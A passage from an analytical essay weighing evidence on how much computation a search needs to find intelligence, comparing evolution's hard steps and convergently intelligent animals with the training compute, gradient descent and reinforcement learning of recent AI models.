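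Erdil uses this to estimate a smaller correction. A model of Hanson's suggests that civilisations that expand through space begin about a billion light years apart. Erdil infers from this that a planet has roughly a 10⁻²⁰ chance of producing such a civilisation in ten billion years. With n hard steps, the chance grows as the nth power of the time available, so if there are ten steps, a hundred times as much time raises the chance by a factor of about 10²⁰.

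The table gives the expected time to complete n equally hard steps, if the chance of completing them all in one habitable period is 10⁻²⁰. It includes the factor n!, which Erdil leaves out of the estimate.

| Equally hard steps | Expected time, in habitable periods |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 10²⁰ |
| 2 | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ |
| 3 | 8 million |
| 6 | 4,300 |
| 10 | 220 |

Ahuja and Schmidt report Erdil's conclusion as an increase of up to six orders of magnitude, from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁷ FLOP. An increase of six orders of magnitude is consistent with between three and four equally hard steps. They add that no correction is necessary if the relevant abilities evolved within the past ten million years, but this assumes that a recent change can't have been a hard step.

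The range also assumes that the steps were about equally hard, and we can't tell from the dates whether they were. Suppose there were two steps, one taking ten habitable periods on average and the other 5 × 10¹⁸. The chance of completing both in a single period is again about 10⁻²⁰, but the expected time is now 5 × 10¹⁸ periods, compared with 1.4 × 10¹⁰ for two equally hard steps. If one step accounted for nearly all the difficulty, the others would hardly reduce the correction. In an infinite universe, the chance per planet could also be far below 10⁻²⁰, as Erdil acknowledges, and then no fixed correction would be certain to be large enough. Six orders of magnitude is therefore a reasonable estimate under one model, but it isn't an upper limit.

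### Animals that became intelligent separately

Selection effects distort the evidence from other intelligent animals much less. Our ancestors must have acquired everything a human mind needs for us to exist, but no other lineage had to acquire the same abilities. Suppose only one planet in a million evolves animals as clever as an octopus from simple worms. Every civilisation would still have ancestors that passed that stage, but hardly any would also find clever animals on a distant branch of the tree of life.

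Shulman and Bostrom discuss three examples:

| Animal | Last common ancestor with humans | Some of its abilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Octopuses | At least 560 million years ago | Memory, visual communication and tool use |
| Crows and ravens | About 300 million years ago | Making tools and deceiving rivals about hidden food |
| Elephants | About 100 million years ago | Tool use, a sense of number and recognising themselves in mirrors |

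The octopus is the example most distantly related to humans. Our last common ancestor was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system, which was also an ancestor of earthworms and nematodes. Octopuses now have more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles. Crows show how intelligent birds can be. Without any training, a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

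The brains of these animals also differ in structure. A crow has no six-layered neocortex like a mammal's, and an octopus has much of its nervous system in its arms. This suggests that quite different arrangements of neurons can support learning and flexible behaviour, so evolution didn't have to find one particular design, as we would expect if the search was tractable.

These cases are strong evidence against a hard step between simple nervous systems and brains like those of crows or elephants. If that stage had needed great luck, several lineages on one planet would be very unlikely to have passed it. But the cases don't show that the number of trials grew polynomially with brain size, because an exponential search could also have succeeded several times if it needed few enough trials at the size of a crow's brain.

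The lineages were not completely independent either, because they shared a planet and the same chemistry, and any unusual advantage of the Earth helped them all. Mammals and birds also spread widely after an asteroid impact killed most of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago. If large brains became useful only because of that disaster, crows and elephants benefited from the same luck as we did. Octopuses are better evidence on this point, because their ancestors lived in the sea and may have depended less on what happened to animals on land.

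### What repeated evolution can't test

Any feature that the common ancestor already had could have needed enormous luck to evolve. All the animals in the table inherited neurons from that ancestor, so their success doesn't show that neurons are easy to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom treat nervous systems as having evolved only once, though some biologists think comb jellies, which resemble jellyfish, evolved theirs separately.

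The ancestor may also have had some less obvious advantage. The eyes of humans, octopuses and flies all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same control genes, which their common ancestor already had, even though the eyes differ so much that they look like a good case of repeated evolution. Similarly, an early nervous system may have contained some mechanism that later made large brains possible. If finding that mechanism took great luck, every descendant would have inherited it, and we would wrongly conclude that intelligence had evolved easily many times.

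No other surviving lineage has evolved language and technology like ours. Shulman and Bostrom warn that animals may behave intelligently because of mechanisms that can't be extended to human-level intelligence, just as a chess program can beat any person without being close to general intelligence. The intelligence of crows and octopuses therefore doesn't rule out a hard step that only human ancestors took.

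The absence of a second technological species is not strong evidence that such a step exists, because the first species to develop technology may prevent others from doing so. Humans have occupied most habitats, driven many animals to extinction and outlasted every other hominin. Even if crows or apes would often produce a technological species within another 20 million years, the first species to develop technology would usually observe no others.

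The evidence from other animals is thus compatible with great luck either before the first nervous systems evolved or late in the human lineage. Early luck could have produced a larger jump, because microbes had far more trials than human ancestors did.

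## What trained AI systems add to the evidence

The success of some attempts to build capable AI systems is free of the selection effect that weakens the evidence from our own evolution, because people would still be here to notice if every attempt had failed. Training a neural network is also a search. It is a search for parameter settings that make the network do well at a task, such as predicting the next word of a text. The parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine how the network turns an input into an output. We know roughly how much computation each successful search took.

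### The cost of a training run

The largest known training run produced Grok 4, a language model from xAI. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the run took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Cotra's figure for all nervous systems, 10⁴¹ FLOP, is 200 trillion times larger. Even the brains of the human lineage since the split from chimpanzees performed about 40 million times as many operations as Grok 4's training.

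Some newer models took less computation to train. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Some of these models advanced the frontier. The figure covers all stages of training, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*. The remaining models may have taken more, and a commenter there supposes that Fable 5, one of the larger models, took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

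A single training run is only the last part of a company's search. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final runs made up about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, and 12% and 23% at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. Multiplying the computation used in Grok 4's run by ten is a reasonable allowance for this other work, though it may be too high because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

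The world's stock of AI chips limits the computation available for training AI systems. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts this stock at the equivalent of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, each of which can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

| Computation | FLOP | How many times larger 10⁴¹ is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most Claude models released in 2026, each | Under 10²⁶ | Over 10¹⁵ |
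| Grok 4's training run | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Ten times that, to allow for experiments | 5 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10¹³ |
| 15 million H100s at full speed for a year | 5 × 10²⁹ | 2 × 10¹¹ |

These ratios depend on how one converts neural activity into FLOP. Comparing energy use avoids that conversion. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 310 gigawatt-hours, or 1.1 × 10¹⁵ joules, though it warns that xAI's public statements are vague. If all nervous systems together used 5 × 10¹¹ watts, as suggested earlier, they used 5 × 10²⁷ joules over 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution, about 4.5 trillion times as much as Grok 4's training. That wattage was partly a guess, but even if it is a thousand times too high, the ratio is still about 4.5 billion.

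### What the systems can do

In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model of that name had helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics and scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The model still fell well short of a perfect score on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a system can carry out tasks using ordinary computer software. It scored 72.6% and took roughly 40 minutes per task.

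Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues would still call such a system a decoy, but a program that solves an open mathematical problem has done more than imitate a mathematician. Mathematicians can check its proof without deciding whether the program thinks. Natural selection also tested only what animals did, so performance is the right basis for comparing what evolution and training found.

The decoy view is more persuasive about breadth. Human brains also control bodies, raise children and cope with situations that nobody has turned into a test. High benchmark scores don't show that training has found anything with that range, but they do show that a search can find systems with some of the most demanding human abilities using a tiny fraction of evolution's computation.

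### A direction for every parameter

Training takes less computation than evolution partly because gradient descent gets far more information from each test than selection does. The network makes a prediction, and the computer compares it with the right answer. It then works backwards through the network to calculate how much a tiny change in each parameter would change the error. Together, these rates of change are called the gradient. The computer adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then repeats this with new examples.

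Calculating the whole gradient takes about twice as much computation as making a prediction. For a network with 10¹¹ parameters, a prediction takes about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP and the gradient another 4 × 10¹¹. Training on 10¹³ words or pieces of words would then take 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the computer instead had to change each parameter separately and predict again to measure its effect, the same training would take about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP, around the level at which Ho and Erdil expect radically different hardware to be necessary.

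In a system with many parameters, trying random changes and keeping the good ones makes much less progress per step than following the gradient. In a space with N dimensions, a small, helpful random step typically achieves about 1/√N of the improvement of an equally long step along the gradient. With 10¹¹ parameters, that is about 1/300,000.

Selection does somewhat better than this comparison suggests. In a sexually reproducing population, if a fraction p carries a variant with an average advantage s, that fraction rises by about s × p × (1 − p) per generation. Selection changes the frequencies of all the common variants at once, each in proportion to its average effect, so the population follows a rough gradient. But the gradient covers only variants that already exist. Each animal born also provides just one number as evidence of their effects, its count of offspring, and that count depends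 mostly on luck.

Evolution could not have used gradient descent on genes, because that method requires a known formula for every step between a parameter and the error. No such formula connects a DNA letter to the number of an animal's grandchildren, and even if one did, nothing in a cell could use it to correct the DNA.

Hardness proofs also apply to training neural networks by gradient descent. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that deciding whether a network of three artificial neurons can fit a given set of examples is NP-hard. Engineers can still train networks with billions of parameters because they don't need a perfect fit and their examples are not the worst case. This is the clearest instance so far of a search that is routine in practice even though it is intractable in general. It makes it more believable that evolution succeeded for similar reasons, but doesn't show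 that it did.

### What the models inherited

The main objection to comparing AI training with evolution is that training started from evolution's results. Language models learn from text that evolved brains wrote, and people with evolved brains designed the networks and the training methods. On this view, training copies from evolution's search rather than replacing it, and copying can take little computation even when the original search took a lot.

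AI companies already copy from one another in this way. Denain and Wu mention Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. A company that can learn from a leader's model should need fewer experiments, and MiniMax did use a larger share of its research computing on final runs than OpenAI. Z.ai, which also trails the leaders, did not, so the evidence for this effect is weak. Still, the computing a follower uses doesn't measure what it took to build the first such model, and the computing AI companies use doesn't measure what evolution needed to find the brain, because they can learn from what evolution produced.

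One way to weigh the objection is to add the computation behind a model's design and training text to the computation used to train it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) counts the operations in published experiments behind the designs of two models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, but leaves out unpublished failures and the researchers' own thinking. If 100,000 people had worked on neural networks for ten years, and each brain performed 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, their brains would have performed about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 60 times as many as Grok 4's training used. The training text comes from many more people over a much longer time. If all 117 billion people ever born had lived to 32, their brains would have performed about 10³⁵ FLOP by Cotra's figures, though hardly any of that went into writing.

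Including the thinking behind the text and the designs does not close the gap, because even 10³⁵ is a million times less than 10⁴¹. The computation counted for AI reaches evolution's total only if it also includes the search that produced brains capable of such thinking. The objection is that this search should be included.

Text seems to pass on much of what that search achieved. It is full of distinctions that are useful to brains, such as those between objects, causes and intentions, so a model doesn't have to discover from raw experience which ones matter. Training on text also rewards partial success. A model that has learned spelling predicts better than one that hasn't, and grammar, facts and reasoning each improve its predictions further. Training on text thus supplies an enormous number of intermediate rewards like those that helped Lenski and colleagues' digital organisms, whereas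 nobody arranged such rewards for the ancestors of humans.

Text records what people wrote, however, not how their neurons produced it. A network starts with random parameters, and training has to find some internal mechanism that produces similar text. Human children also get language and knowledge from other people, and a person who grew up without either would not prove theorems, so discounting a model's abilities because it learned from others would mean discounting most human abilities too.

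A fairer comparison would be between the genome and the network's design and training method, since each specifies a learner. The code for a basic language model and its training takes only a few hundred lines, which suggests that at least one kind of powerful learner has a short description. But it is a different kind of learner from a brain and needs far more text. A person may hear and read a few hundred million words by adulthood, while 10¹³ words or pieces of words, the scale of a language model's training data, is tens of thousands of times more. Perhaps the brain needs less because the genome already encodes useful assumptions about the world. AI training has not shown how much computation it takes to find a learner that needs as little text as the one evolution found.

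### Learning by trial and error

After a model has learned to predict text, companies usually train it further by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and receives scores. This stage is closer to natural selection than text prediction is, because a long attempt may earn only a single score. It also depends less on imitation, so it can help researchers separate what models discover from what they copy.

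Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. 机器之心 reports figures from the same article that show how much reinforcement learning can add. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, 0.904, and o3 was barely better at 0.902. On Anthropic's index of general capability, the three models scored 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than any of them, with a loss of 0.876, but scored only 137. Better imitation of human text therefore can't explain most of the improvement from GPT-4o to o3.

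Reinforcement learning still needs the first stage, training on text. Suppose solving a problem takes one particular sequence of 100 words from a vocabulary of 50,000. An untrained network that picks words at random would succeed about once in 10⁴⁷⁰ attempts. If a model trained on text gets each word right 95% of the time, it succeeds about once in 170 attempts, which is often enough to learn from. Real problems have many acceptable solutions, so the first figure is too pessimistic, but a random network would still almost never earn a reward. People also write most of the tasks and decide what counts as success.

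Some systems have learned without human examples. DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, began with random moves and the rules of chess, shogi or Go, and became stronger than the leading programs by playing against itself. It played about 44 million games of chess. Self-play avoids the problem of missing rewards because the opponent is always equally good, so even a beginner wins some games and small improvements show up in the results.

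AlphaZero is good evidence that a search can find expert skill without copying it from anyone. But each trained network played only one board game. The rules let a computer simulate every position exactly, each game had a definite result, and losing a game wasted only time. People also designed the network and its look-ahead procedure. Lenski and colleagues' digital organisms had even less help, but the most they evolved to perform was a simple logical operation. No system has acquired anything like general human abilities through search without copying from people.

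### How the cost grows with ability

Unlike evolution, AI training provides a series of searches of different sizes, with estimates of the computation used in many of them. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020, while the best score on Epoch's own capability index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The index combines benchmark results and has no known relation to the size of a mind, so these figures don't show how the computation needed grows with size. If the points measured size, the growth would look exponential, at least 12% per point. If every 14 points corresponded to a doubling in size, the same figures would imply polynomial growth, with a mind of size n needing computation proportional to about n²·³.

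The trend also reflects both larger training runs and better methods. According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that better algorithms have driven most of the recent progress, and that a company might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in one run. The computation needed to reach a given ability therefore depends heavily on what the searcher already knows. Epoch AI also has to infer the computation for some models from their benchmark scores, so those estimates can't be used to test how ability depends on computation.

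Trained AI systems show that a search using gradient descent, human text and human designers can feasibly find capable systems. This rules out the claim that no search on Earth could have enough computation to find them. It doesn't establish how much computation a search without any of these advantages would need. The only estimate of that based on a success is still 10⁴¹ FLOP, and it comes from a single planet, where evolution may have been lucky.
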